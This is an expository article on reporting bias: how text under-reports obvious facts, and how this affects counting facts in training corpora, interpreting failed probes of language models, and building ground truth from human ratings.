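# Reporting bias and the interpretation of failed probes in language models

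## What reporting bias is and what a failed probe could mean

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something is true or happens and how often people write about it. Gordon and Van Durme named it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They worked with Knext, a program that parses sentences about particular people and things and derives general claims from them, such as "a person may have eyes". From a large collection of newspapers, novels, encyclopedia articles and weblogs, Knext derived that claim 934,721 times and the claim that a person may have a spleen 1,568 times. Nearly everyone has both, but judging by these counts, eyes would be about 600 times as common as spleens.

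Much of the work on extracting knowledge from text had relied on counts of this kind, assuming that frequent claims are probably true or typical. The assumption is reasonable (Knext also extracted the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun more often than the reverse), but it fails for things that everybody already knows.

Language models learn from the same sort of text. When a model fails a test for some ordinary fact, reporting bias may be the cause, meaning that hardly anyone wrote the fact down and the model had nothing to learn it from. But several other causes can produce much the same result.

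### Why people leave out the obvious

The usual account starts with the philosopher H. P. Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation generally follow a Cooperative Principle, which is to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. One of several maxims he placed under this principle, the maxim of quantity, is to be as informative as needed and no more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry illustrates it with two people building a house: Jane, who is helping Kelly, hands over more than one nail when the job needs several. Someone who reports meeting "a man with two legs" violates the maxim by saying more than the listener needs.

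Breaking the maxim by stating the obvious can give readers a false belief, which is a better reason to leave the obvious out than saving space. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, analyse an experiment in which 193 people read short stories where a character mentions something predictable. In one, David runs into Mary as she leaves a restaurant and tells a friend, "She ate there!" Readers then estimated how often Mary eats when she goes to a restaurant, and explained their estimate. In half of the 1,056 responses analysed across the stories, readers had inferred that the activity was somehow unusual for the person described. In 43% they drew no such inference. The share of responses with this inference ranged from about 15% for one story to 71% for another.

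Reporting bias requires only that writers tend to skip what they expect readers to know, which is a much weaker assumption than Grice's full theory. That theory has many critics, but their objections mainly concern how a listener works out what a speaker meant. The Stanford entry points out that many conversations take place between adversaries, and that people also imply things in private journals, where there is no conversation to cooperate in. Most of what a language model trains on isn't conversation either. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also write about what interests them, a motive they regard as more psychological or social than linguistic.

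The same habits affect picture captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that a person captioning a photograph of two pets will write "a cat and a dog" and leave out which one is on the left, since nobody asked. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge public collection of web images and text, describe a visible spatial relation. Captions therefore leave out nearly a whole kind of information, as well as individual facts.

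### Which facts go unwritten

Gordon and Van Durme propose five hypotheses about what people report. The one closest to Grice is that the more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the main point of an utterance. People mention a pencil's colour when it is blue, but seldom when it is yellow. The same applies to consequences. "I paid for the book and then I owned it" sounds odd because paying already implies owning, while "I crashed my car. It was totalled" sounds fine because a crash can cause anything from a scratch to a wreck. The restriction to the main point matters because people do convey expected facts when talking about something else, as when someone who complains that both legs hurt implies that they have two.

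But people also give unsurprising information when it concerns things they care about. A report on a forest fire in California will count the homes destroyed and the people killed, but probably not the chipmunks killed. A description of a new acquaintance may well mention brown hair, even though it is common.

Writers leave out trivial things, even unusual ones. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but writers are likely to mention only the pregnancy.

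Reporting bias also varies by genre. Sports pages over-report matches compared with crimes, and an encyclopedia over-reports different things from a novel. The reporting bias of a corpus therefore depends on its mixture of texts.

Finally, some knowledge is so basic that people never state it. They are born with it or learn it from physical experience before they can talk. Examples are that a solid object keeps its shape, that nobody can be in two places at once, and that you can't grab what is out of reach. Gordon and Van Durme also include certain facts about words in this category, such as that "above" and "below" exclude each other and that dying entails becoming dead.

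Gordon and Van Durme support these hypotheses with examples and offer them as a prompt for further study. A full account would need real-world frequencies for all the kinds of fact in question, which they did not have. Unless somebody measures value separately, the hypotheses can also fit almost any count after the event. For example, two legs and brown hair are both expected, so expectation explains why writers omit the legs, and value explains why they mention the hair. Eyes and spleens are equally expected, so expectation alone can't explain why writers mention eyes more often. Presumably people have more to say about eyes, while a spleen comes up when something has gone wrong with it.

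### Under-reported facts and obscure facts

A fact is under-reported when people state it in writing much less often than its frequency in the world would suggest. A low count alone doesn't make a fact under-reported. Few texts mention that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but this fact is obscure rather than under-reported, because it happened once, to one band, and texts on the subject state it outright. Having a spleen is under-reported, because billions of people have one and writers rarely mention it. Even a fact with a high count can be under-reported. Plenty of sentences mention breathing, but they are still very few for something everybody does all day.

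According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), writers leave many commonsense facts unstated and discuss unusual events at length, while impossible events are nearly absent from the text that models train on. A low count can therefore mean either that something is too obvious to mention or that it never happens.

Research on rare knowledge mostly concerns obscure facts, so applying it to reporting bias requires care. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and compared those from little-visited pages with those from popular ones. Given the article's text up to the missing answer, Google's Gemini-3-Pro could supply 94.5% of the facts from little-visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Of the facts it could supply in context, it reliably answered questions about 63.3% in the obscure group and 84.6%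 in the popular group when it had neither the article nor step-by-step reasoning. Wikipedia states all of these facts explicitly, so the results show how obscurity affects the model but leave open how models handle facts that people don't bother to write down.

### Language models and two ways of testing them

A language model is a neural network that learns from text by predicting words. Some models, such as GPT-2 and nearly all current chatbots, learn to predict the next word from the words before it. Others, such as BERT and RoBERTa, learn to predict hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the words that were actually in the text more probable. Training therefore favours truth only so far as it helps the model predict what somebody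 wrote.

The network passes text through a stack of layers before making a prediction. At each layer, it computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each word, called the word's representation at that layer. People can't understand these numbers by reading them, so researchers train probes.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's representations contain the typical colours of objects. She labels a list of objects with their colours, runs the names through the model with its parameters frozen, and saves the vectors from one layer. Then she trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the colour from the vector, and tests it on objects that it did not see in training. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) writes the representation of an input *x* at layer *l* as *f*ₗ(*x*), and the probe as a function *g* that maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a prediction of the property *z*. The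 simplest probes are linear, which means they only take weighted sums of the numbers in the vector. A successful linear probe identifies a direction in the representation space that correlates with the property. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress two limits. A probe can find only what somebody has defined well enough to label, and its success shows a correlation, which leaves open whether the model uses the information.

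Belinkov asks how to interpret a probe that scores 87.8. The score means very little by itself, because if 85% of the objects on the list are brown, a classifier that always guesses brown scores 85. Researchers therefore compare a probe with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common label, or training the same probe on a copy of the network with random parameters. A result is negative if the probe does no better than its baseline, or if it does clearly worse than it does on comparable properties.

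A prompt test, which papers often call zero-shot probing, involves no extra training. The researcher gives the model an unfinished sentence and looks at the probabilities it assigns to possible completions. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) gave BERT the words "The person is" followed by a blank. Its most probable completions were "killed" (7.5%), "married" (6.6%) and "dying" (4.2%), and "breathing" was not in the top ten.

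### Four explanations of a negative result

A probe of a language model's anatomical knowledge might succeed for eyes and hearts but fail for spleens. Early work on probing tended to treat such a failure as evidence that the model lacked the information. Belinkov quotes a 2018 paper that says "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". A slightly more careful 2017 paper, also quoted by Belinkov, allowed that the information might be present in a form the model can't use, but this still leaves out most of the possible explanations.

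The text may not contain the fact. This is the most severe form of reporting bias, and Gordon and Van Durme ended their paper worrying that reporting bias might set an upper bound on how much human knowledge a system can learn from text. But this explains the failure only if the text doesn't even hint at the fact. For example, a remark that a patient manages well without a spleen implies that most people have one.

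The evidence for this explanation is mixed. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that language models' errors about the colours of objects correlated with the reporting bias for those objects. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that PaLM and GPT-3, which are far larger but also learned from text alone, overcame some of that bias. So a large enough model can learn typical colours from enough text. For models that combine images and text, however, Kamath and colleagues found that more data and more parameters did not by default bring the ability to count or judge spatial relations, though captions written by people instructed to include such details did help. Most of the models in that comparison date from before 2025.

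A model may also fail to learn a fact that its training text contains. Calderon and colleagues tested models on facts from Wikipedia, a staple of training data. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the passage that leads up to the answer, got the answer right in more than half of its gradable attempts. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion version failed to encode 23%. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98%. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this check might miss some facts that are in the model. Under-reporting could also contribute to failures to learn, if a large model can learn a fact from a few scattered mentions but a small one can't.

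A model can also have a fact that the test fails to detect. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or who married whom, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, one right answer and one wrong, in which the right answer scored higher. Measured knowledge was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, when the score came from a linear probe on the model's representations than when it came from the model's own word probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A researcher who saw only the model's output would have concluded that it didn't know those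 answers.

Prompt tests are also poor evidence of whether a model knows under-reported facts. A model that knew anatomy perfectly should still complete "inside the body there is a" with "heart" far more often than with "spleen", because it predicts text and people write "heart" there more often. Trained probes avoid this problem, but a linear probe will miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, and any probe will miss information in a layer that nobody examined.

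The last explanation is that the test itself is flawed, either in what it counts as true or in its sample. Shwartz and Choi built a colour test from Wikipedia sentences in which a colour describes a noun, hiding the colour for the model to fill in. In those sentences, the most common colour for a banana was green. A model that answered "yellow" where the original sentence said "green" was marked wrong, so reporting bias had affected the answer key. Shwartz and Choi warn that answers taken from a corpus in this way are not ground truth.

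Small samples can also make a probe fail, and this is harder to notice. Researchers often have few labelled examples of the property they are testing for, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more data to train. With only 20 test items and a baseline of 50%, a probe whose real accuracy is 65% will beat the baseline at the usual 5% significance level only about one time in four. The rest of the time, the researcher gets a negative result even though the representations contain the property.

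## Counting how often a fact is stated in text

To show that writers under-report a fact, a researcher has to find out how often they state it and how often it is true. To test this for the fact that bananas are yellow, she lists wordings that would state it, such as "yellow banana", "bananas are yellow" and "the banana was yellow", and counts them in a large corpus. The total grows with the size of the corpus and with how much people write about bananas, so she normalises it, for instance by dividing it by the number of times the corpus mentions bananas. She then compares the result with an estimate, from a source other than text, of what proportion of bananas are yellow.

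The arithmetic is easy, but the answer can depend heavily on which wordings she lists and what she divides by.

### Actions, races and crashes

Gordon and Van Durme took many of their counts from Google's Web 1T data, a table of how often each short sequence of n words (an n-gram) occurs in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. In this table, "murdered" occurs about four times as often as "breathed" (2,843,529 times versus 725,034), although people breathe far more often than they murder. "Was late" occurs 15 times as often as "was on time".

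The murder ratio is clearly wrong, but it is hard to tell how wrong without statistics. Inhaling and exhaling make a better test because the true ratio is almost exactly one. "Inhaled" occurs 984,613 times and "exhaled" 168,985 times, a ratio of nearly six to one. Part of the excess probably comes from phrases like "inhaled steroids", where "inhaled" is an adjective, which a plain word count can't distinguish from the verb.

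Knext put murder and breathing in the opposite order. It produced 41,215 instances of the claim that a person may breathe and 16,890 of the claim that a person may murder someone. This is at least partly because Knext discards claims about murder that don't mention a victim, though the two methods also ran on different texts, which may explain some of the difference. Their ratios of murder to breathing differ by a factor of almost ten. Their ratios of eyes to spleens are closer, at 600 to 1 for Knext and about 390 to 1 for counts of phrases like "her eyes" and "my spleen" in the web data.

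In the web data, "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Because writers may just avoid the word "lost", Gordon and Van Durme also counted neutral phrases such as "took part in the race" and "entered the race". Together these occur 22,512 times, about a third as often as "won the race", even though every winner also took part. Likewise, "won the academy award" occurs 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" 4,551 times.

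Gordon and Van Durme could compare text counts with official statistics only for crashes. They counted phrases such as "car crash" and "car accident" in the web data and took the number of real crashes from the US Department of Transportation. The last column here shows the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes, 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
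|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.40 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.65 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The crashes happened in one country in one year, while people on the web write about crashes from any place and time, including fictional ones. So 0.40 doesn't mean that 40% of car crashes got a mention. Only the ratios between the rows mean anything. If *m* is the number of mentions and *e* the number of events, the reporting bias towards planes over cars is

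(*m*(plane) / *e*(plane)) ÷ (*m*(car) / *e*(car)) = 7,276 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 18,000.

This would be 1 if writers mentioned both kinds of crash at the same rate. For motorcycles over cars it is about 6.6.

Even the ratios assume that the crashes people wrote about involved roughly the same mix of vehicles as American crashes in 2006. That can't be exactly right, since the count of 83 is small and varies from year to year, and flying was more dangerous in earlier decades. But the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. If planes were a hundred times more common among the crashes people had in mind than among the official ones, the ratio would still be about 180. Someone who learned about crashes only from these phrases would expect about 35 plane crashes for every 100 car crashes, while the official figures give about 2 for every 100,000.

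Gordon and Van Durme's own table divides by distance instead. It gives one crash per 122,209 miles on a motorcycle, one per 387,562 miles in a car and one per 80 million miles in a plane. These figures measure how dangerous each form of travel is. For reporting bias, it is better to divide mentions by crashes, because the question is how likely a crash is to be written about once it has happened. Average mentions per crash also hide how uneven the coverage is. A single air disaster can produce thousands of articles, and most car crashes probably get none.

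### How often text mentions a colour

Actions and crashes are events that can be counted, but an object's typical colour is not, so Paik and colleagues used mentions of the object instead in *The World of an Octopus*. For 521 everyday objects, they counted how often one of the eleven basic English colour words came directly before the object's name, and divided by how often the object was mentioned.

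Write φ(*o*) for the number of times a corpus mentions object *o*, and φ(*c*, *o*) for the number of times colour word *c* comes directly before it. The share of the object's mentions that carry a colour word, as a percentage, is

Freq(*o*) = 100 × Σ φ(*c*, *o*) / φ(*o*),

where the sum runs over all eleven colours. The distribution over colours, given that the writer mentions one, is

P(*c* | *o*) = φ(*c*, *o*) / Σ φ(*c*′, *o*),

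where *c*′ runs over the same eleven colours.

Suppose a corpus mentions bananas 10,000 times, with "green" directly before the word 432 times, "yellow" 100 times and no other colour. Then Freq(banana) is 5.32%, P(green | banana) is 0.81 and P(yellow | banana) is 0.19. These counts are invented, but the ratio of green to yellow comes from Google's table of n-grams from scanned books, where Paik and colleagues found "green banana" 332% more often than "yellow banana", or 4.32 times as often.

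The two formulas measure different problems. A low Freq means writers seldom mention the colour, which a large enough corpus could make up for. A distorted P means that when writers do mention a colour, it is mostly the wrong one, so more text of the same kind won't help.

Paik and colleagues expected Freq to be lowest for objects with one typical colour, because readers will assume that colour without being told. They used people's ratings to sort the objects into 198 with one typical colour (carrots, spinach), 208 with several (apples, street lights) and 115 that could be any colour (shirts, cars). They calculated Freq in the book data, in Wikipedia, and in VQA, a collection of questions that people wrote about pictures.

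| Objects | Google Books n-grams | Wikipedia | VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical colour | 5.60% | 1.51% | 0.73% |
| Several typical colours | 9.69% | 1.85% | 2.17% |
| Any colour | 20.26% | 3.00% | 2.64% |

All three sources have the expected order, but the levels differ a lot. A claim like "writers give the colour of a carrot about 6% of the time" would be true only of books. Part of the gap between objects could also come from the kind of text they appear in rather than from what readers already know. Shirts and cars turn up in descriptions of people and scenes, where writers give colours freely, while carrots and spinach turn up in recipes.

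The distributions over colours were often wrong as well. For only 43.9% of objects with one typical colour in the book data, and 25.3% in Wikipedia, the most frequent colour word matched the colour that people rated most typical.

Some of the Wikipedia errors may be noise. A quarter of the objects have about 2,000 mentions or fewer there. If 1.5% of 2,000 mentions include a colour word, that gives 30 colour words spread over eleven colours, so a few odd phrases could decide which colour is the most frequent. Noise can't explain the errors in the book data, where three-quarters of the objects have more than 1.6 million mentions. At the average rate, each of those objects would have tens of thousands of colour words. Either writers mention untypical colours more often than typical ones, or the method is counting the wrong phrases.

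### How counts mislead

Counting a colour only when it comes directly before the object misses "bananas are yellow" and "the banana had turned yellow". This could matter a lot for typical colours, because an author who does state the general fact, as in a children's book, will probably use a full sentence. A researcher can check whether it matters by also counting the longer wordings and seeing if the ranking of the colours changes.

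Writers also refer to things without using their full names. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled every mention of about 7 million people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia. The American football team the Buffalo Bills, for example, also appears as "Buffalo", "the Bills" and "the team". They used Wikipedia's links, a program that matches names to entities, and another that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. They then compared searches using these labels with ordinary string searches for 1,000 entities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the passages found were about the right entity. Searching by label found more correct passages than string search for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the kind of string search.

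Searching for the other names as well made the string searches worse, because a name like "Buffalo" can also mean a city or an animal. As the searches retrieved more passages per entity, the share that were correct fell to 84% for the exact official name, and to 27% when all the other names were included and capitals ignored. The labelled search stayed above 97%. Adding wordings to a list can therefore do more harm than good unless somebody checks what they match.

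Wrong matches can distort counts of everyday facts as badly as counts of names. In "orange juice", a colour word comes directly before an object but doesn't describe its colour, and some of the web's mentions of "car accidents" must come from lawyers' advertisements. Gordon and Van Durme found that Knext had learned "lies may be true" from mentions of the film *True Lies*, and "pigs may fly" from the idiom. A sentence that denies a claim can also add to its count. They suggest this as one possible reason for the 126 times Knext derived the claim that the Sun goes round the Earth.

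The usual check is to read a random sample of matches and multiply the count by the fraction that are correct. Kamath and colleagues did this with 100 samples for each kind of keyword, which cut the estimate for number words in LAION's captions from 8.8% of captions to 1.7%. A sample of 100 gives only a rough correction. If 20 of the matches are correct, the true fraction could easily be anywhere from 13% to 29%, so the corrected count is uncertain by a factor of two. Reading matches also doesn't show how many statements the search missed. Estimating that requires reading text the search didn't select, nearly all of which will be irrelevant.

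A search that is accurate in one corpus may not be accurate in another. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched ten corpora for phone numbers and read 100 matches from each. In one collection of scientific papers, all 100 were phone numbers, compared with 31% in another collection of papers and 7% in LAION.

Repeated text also inflates counts. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's Llama, were exact copies of other documents in it. In The Pile, the share was over 60%, partly because its makers deliberately repeated some sources. C4, a corpus of web pages, has no exact copies because its makers removed them, but it still contains large groups of pages generated from one template, such as phone-lookup pages that differ only in the number. If one such template contained the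 words "yellow banana", its pages could outnumber all other mentions of the colour of bananas in the corpus.

Whether to remove duplicate texts depends on the question. A researcher studying what people choose to write should count each text once. Gordon and Van Durme suggest counting only distinct references, partly because hundreds of websites repeat the same song lyrics. But a researcher studying what a model learned from should keep any copies that the model trained on. Doing both counts is useful because a large difference between them suggests that a few repeated texts account for it.

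The most common problem is that researchers count facts in one corpus and test a model trained on another. Paik and colleagues counted colours in books, Wikipedia and VQA, then tested models such as GPT-2, which was trained on a collection of web pages that OpenAI never released. An open imitation of that corpus exists, but it isn't the same text. Elazar and colleagues list ten corpora and the models associated with them, and for six of the corpora, a listed model was trained on a somewhat different version. The training data for the leading commercial models is mostly secret. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) says that open datasets give "some proxy" for it.

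The order of Paik and colleagues' three groups of objects was the same in three very different sources, so it probably holds in GPT-2's training text as well, though the exact percentages probably differ.

### Searching real training data

A few developers have released models together with the text they trained on. The best known are Pythia, which trained on The Pile, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo family, whose earlier models trained on an open corpus called Dolma. Researchers can count how often a fact is stated in the training data of these models, but they need special tools because reading through trillions of words for every query would take too long.

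Elazar and colleagues built one such tool, WIMBD, named after their paper "What's In My Big Data?" It covers more than 35 terabytes of text across ten corpora, using an index that lists which documents contain each word. It can count the documents that contain a phrase, or that contain both "banana" and "yellow". But two words in the same document may be unrelated, especially if the document is long. The longest document in The Pile is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with over 28 million tokens (words or pieces of words), so it must contain almost any pair of common words.

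*Infini-gram* (2024) uses a different structure called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "yellow banana" begins are therefore listed together. The program finds the first and last of them, much as one looks up a word in a dictionary, and gets the count from the distance between them, without reading through the occurrences in between. The original version covered 5 trillion tokens from Dolma, RedPajama, The Pile and C4, and could count a phrase in RedPajama in under 20 milliseconds on average. Anyone can query it online, and the indexes listed on its *API Endpoint* page include one of about 4.6 trillion tokens for the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters.

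Infini-gram also accepts queries for two terms within a chosen distance of each other, which would catch "the banana had turned yellow". When a term is very common, the program looks at only a sample of its occurrences, and its developers warn that a query for "birds" and "oil" together might return zero for this reason. Somebody studying reporting bias could mistake this false zero for evidence that nobody writes the fact down. Raising the sampling limit from its default of 50,000 occurrences, up to a maximum of 500,000, makes a false zero less likely.

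Suffix arrays take up several times as much space as the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with a compressed index used in genetics, which takes up only 44% as much space as the text. This let them cover 46 terabytes of text, including The Pile, the 17-terabyte training corpus DCLM-baseline, and three snapshots of the web from early 2025. The snapshots could help update Gordon and Van Durme's counts of 2006 web text. But the tool finds only exact strings, so researchers still have to think of every wording of a fact.

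*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds phrases resembling a query, allowing for different, extra or missing words. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. The program compares words by their vectors, which are close together for words that people use in similar ways. To keep the number of candidate phrases from growing too large, it works through the query one word at a time and drops a candidate as soon as it finds that the opening words never occur in the corpus.

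A search based on this kind of similarity can match phrases that name different colours. On a scale where an exact match scores 1, "bronze medals" scores about 0.62 as a match for "gold medal", so a search for "yellow banana" may well return "green banana", the phrase the researcher most needs to count separately. The program lists the phrases it matched, so she can use it to find wordings she hadn't thought of and then count the right ones with an exact search.

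All these tools treat a corpus as a finished collection, but a model is trained on it in pieces. Training software cuts text into sequences of fixed length, and the model never processes words from different sequences together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, wrote a program called Batch Search that counts within these sequences, in the order in which OLMo received them. It can therefore count how often two words had appeared together by any point in training. They searched for about 10,000 terms in roughly 2 trillion tokens of Dolma, which took 900 processors about a day. For the finished model, the results were close to WIMBD's counts over whole documents, which were slightly higher. WIMBD is therefore probably good enough for studying a finished model, at least for named things like those on their list.

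OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the other direction, starting from something a model has written and finding passages in the training data with the same wording. It can't measure how often a fact is stated, but it can quickly show whether an unexpected answer has an obvious source.

### What recent studies have counted

With these tools, researchers could repeat Gordon and Van Durme's counts on the exact text a modern model trained on. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such a count for everyday facts like breathing or having a spleen. Kamath and colleagues' work on captions comes closest. The other recent studies count people, places and encyclopedic facts, but their methods and some of their findings are useful here.

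*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a sentence as stating a fact if the sentence mentions both of the things the fact connects. It first reduces words to their dictionary form, so that "bananas" and "banana" match. Merullo and colleagues use the same idea but allow the two terms to be anywhere in the same training sequence. They cite earlier work that found this approach quite accurate for encyclopedic facts.

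The rule is reasonable for France and Paris, because a sentence containing both names often implies that one is the capital of the other. It works less well for everyday facts, because a sentence containing both "person" and "breathe" may be about someone who can't breathe. Merullo and colleagues left out associations such as the one between pilots and men because a reader can pick them up without any particular word appearing in the text. The same is true of under-reported facts that text only implies, such as people having two legs.

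Some evidence suggests that co-occurrence counts measure what a model learns from. Gottesman and colleagues trained small models on their labelled Wikipedia and asked them about people, places and works. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer predicted the models' accuracy better than the number that mentioned either one alone or the number of visits to the Wikipedia pages. For facts that came up often, the models also did better when the passages used full names rather than pronouns or descriptions. A list of only explicit wordings may therefore miss less of what a model learns from than of what a human reader would understand. However, these findings are correlational, and the largest model had only 1 billion parameters.

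Models' judgments of how well known something is also seem to depend on how often it is mentioned in their training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' popularity judgments with the number of mentions in OLMo's training data and with Wikipedia-based measures of popularity. The judgments followed the number of mentions more closely, especially when the model had to choose the more popular of two things, and the effect was strongest in larger models. If the same holds for events, a model asked whether plane crashes or motorcycle crashes are more common might well answer based on how often people write about them. The study covered only entities and left events and claims for later work.

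People's familiarity with a thing doesn't follow its frequency in text very closely. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) measured how common a concept is by retrieving passages with a related meaning instead of matching keywords, and found no consistent link between this measure and how recognisable the concept is. It cites a 2018 study by Tanaka-Ishii and Terada in which common words were familiar to people, but familiar words were not necessarily common. We would expect this if people leave out what everyone knows.

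## Getting a measure of the truth that does not come from text

A researcher who takes both her counts and her standard of truth from text may find no reporting bias, however much there is. For example, if bananas are mostly green in a corpus, they will also be mostly green in an answer key drawn from that corpus, so comparing the two will show no bias.

Shwartz and Choi's colour test takes its answers from Wikipedia sentences, and it shows how a model can score higher on such a test by becoming more biased. They kept 10,000 of the sentences for testing and used the rest, more than a million, to train BERT and RoBERTa further. Before that training, the larger versions of both models had neither green nor yellow among their top three colours for a tasty banana. Afterwards both put green first, as the Wikipedia sentences do, and the larger BERT's overall test score rose from 56% to 70%. Shwartz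 and Choi hadn't checked the sentences by hand, and they note that the set includes oddities like a "blue cat".

The problem comes from counting mentions, so text can still be a good authority when we don't count them. One statement in an anatomy textbook is enough to establish that people have spleens. For another experiment in the same paper, on how often people do things like breathe and eat, Shwartz and Choi took the real frequencies from published US statistics. Those statistics are also text, but they don't depend on how often people mention breathing.

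### Asking people about colours

Nobody publishes statistics on the colours of everyday objects such as bananas, so Paik and colleagues asked people. *The World of an Octopus* describes the resulting Color Dataset (CoDa). They started with the objects labelled in Open Images, a large photograph collection, and dropped any that Wikipedia mentions fewer than 25 times ("dog bed" appears 19 times). From the remaining 687 they removed words for people, broad categories such as "food", transparent things such as windows, and names of more than two words, which left 521 objects. The 25-mention minimum is low, but it helps to keep obscure objects out of a test meant for under-reported facts.

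Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, saw the name of an object and rated from 1 to 5 how often it comes in each of 11 colours. They could skip an object if they were unsure about it. Paik and colleagues converted each person's ratings for an object into percentages that add up to 100%, then averaged each colour's percentage across people.

Each batch of 25 objects included spinach as a control, and the researchers rejected the batch unless the worker rated spinach more than 50% green. They also compared each worker's ratings for an object with the average, and discarded the worker's ratings if the two ranked the colours in broadly opposite orders (a Kendall rank correlation below zero). This removed only 10 sets of ratings. One worker had rated stop signs as equally red, yellow and green, probably thinking of traffic lights.

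To sort the objects into groups, the researchers arranged each object's percentages from largest to smallest, ignoring which colours they belonged to. A lemon, at 73% yellow, then has a similar profile to any other object with one dominant colour. Wine has a flatter profile, with 90% spread over red, white, pink and purple. The k-means algorithm then divided the profiles into three groups, for objects with one typical colour, several, or any, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much distributions differ.

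CoDa is much better than a text count, but its percentages aren't real frequencies. Suppose a worker gives lemons 5 for yellow, the lowest rating of 1 for green and brown, and nothing for the other colours. Yellow gets 5/7, or 71%, even if she believes that 99 lemons in 100 are yellow. Workers selected 6.2 colours per object on average, so the percentages could easily understate the main colour of many objects. The order of the colours is probably more reliable than their percentages.

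The workers also all lived in the United States. Paik and colleagues point out that carrots come in more colours in some Asian countries, and that the colour of American fire hydrants depends on the place and the water source. A model trained on English from around the world might therefore differ from CoDa without being wrong. The spinach control catches workers who click at random, but not those who are sincerely mistaken.

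Measuring colours from photographs would avoid relying on people's memories. Paik and colleagues tried this and gave up, because lighting varies, software doesn't separate objects cleanly from their backgrounds, and it is hard to match pixel values to the colours people see. They would have needed people to check the results anyway.

### Features that people list and features that they verify

For properties other than colour, researchers often use feature norms, which psychologists collect by asking people to describe things. The best-known set, which Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005, covers 541 living and nonliving things. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) added a British set of 638. For each thing, 30 people typed at least five features, using forms such as "has", "is" and "made of".

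These lists also have a reporting bias. Of the 30 people who described a turtle, 23 said that it has a shell and 18 that it swims, but only two are recorded as saying that it has a head. Both had also said that it has a *small* head, and the software that processed the answers splits such a feature in two, so it seems that neither set out to say that turtles have heads. Presumably, the same conversational habits that keep heads out of ordinary writing also keep them out of these lists. People also tend to list what distinguishes a thing from similar things, and *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025) notes that they favour features that are easy to put into words.

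Cut-offs make the gaps larger. McRae's norms include a feature only if at least five of the 30 people gave it, which would remove the turtle's head. The CSLB norms include any feature that at least two people gave. With the same cut-off applied to the 415 things in both sets, CSLB's British participants gave an average of 14.4 features per thing and McRae's gave 12.2. The number of features a thing has in one set correlates at only 0.35 with the number it has in the other. The length of a list therefore depends a good deal on who made it and how.

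A feature missing from the norms can still be true, but it is easy to treat it as false when training a probe. Suppose a researcher uses the norms to label which animals have heads. The norms list heads for only a few animals, so the probe might find good information about heads in the model's representations and still score badly. The errors will be concentrated in obvious features, which are the ones she wants to study, so she could easily blame the model's training text for a fault in her labels.

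The remedy is to have people verify features, by showing them each pair of a thing and a feature and asking whether the thing has the feature. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of having a long neck. People list this feature for giraffes and swans but for little else, yet when asked, most agree that ducks, beer bottles and cellos have one too.

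Verification has its own difficulties. When Suresh and colleagues collected at least five judgments on each of 10,545 pairs, people disagreed about roughly 40% of them. Some disagreement is inevitable with questions like whether an alligator has ears. The answers also depend on the instructions, which in this study told people to answer yes if a feature is sometimes true, such as "brown" for a dog. Under that rule a banana is both yellow and green, so the answers show which colours are possible but not which is typical. Graded ratings keep more information about what is typical. *Seeing What Tastes Good* uses a set of these, in which people rated 534 concepts for 65 attributes on a seven-point scale.

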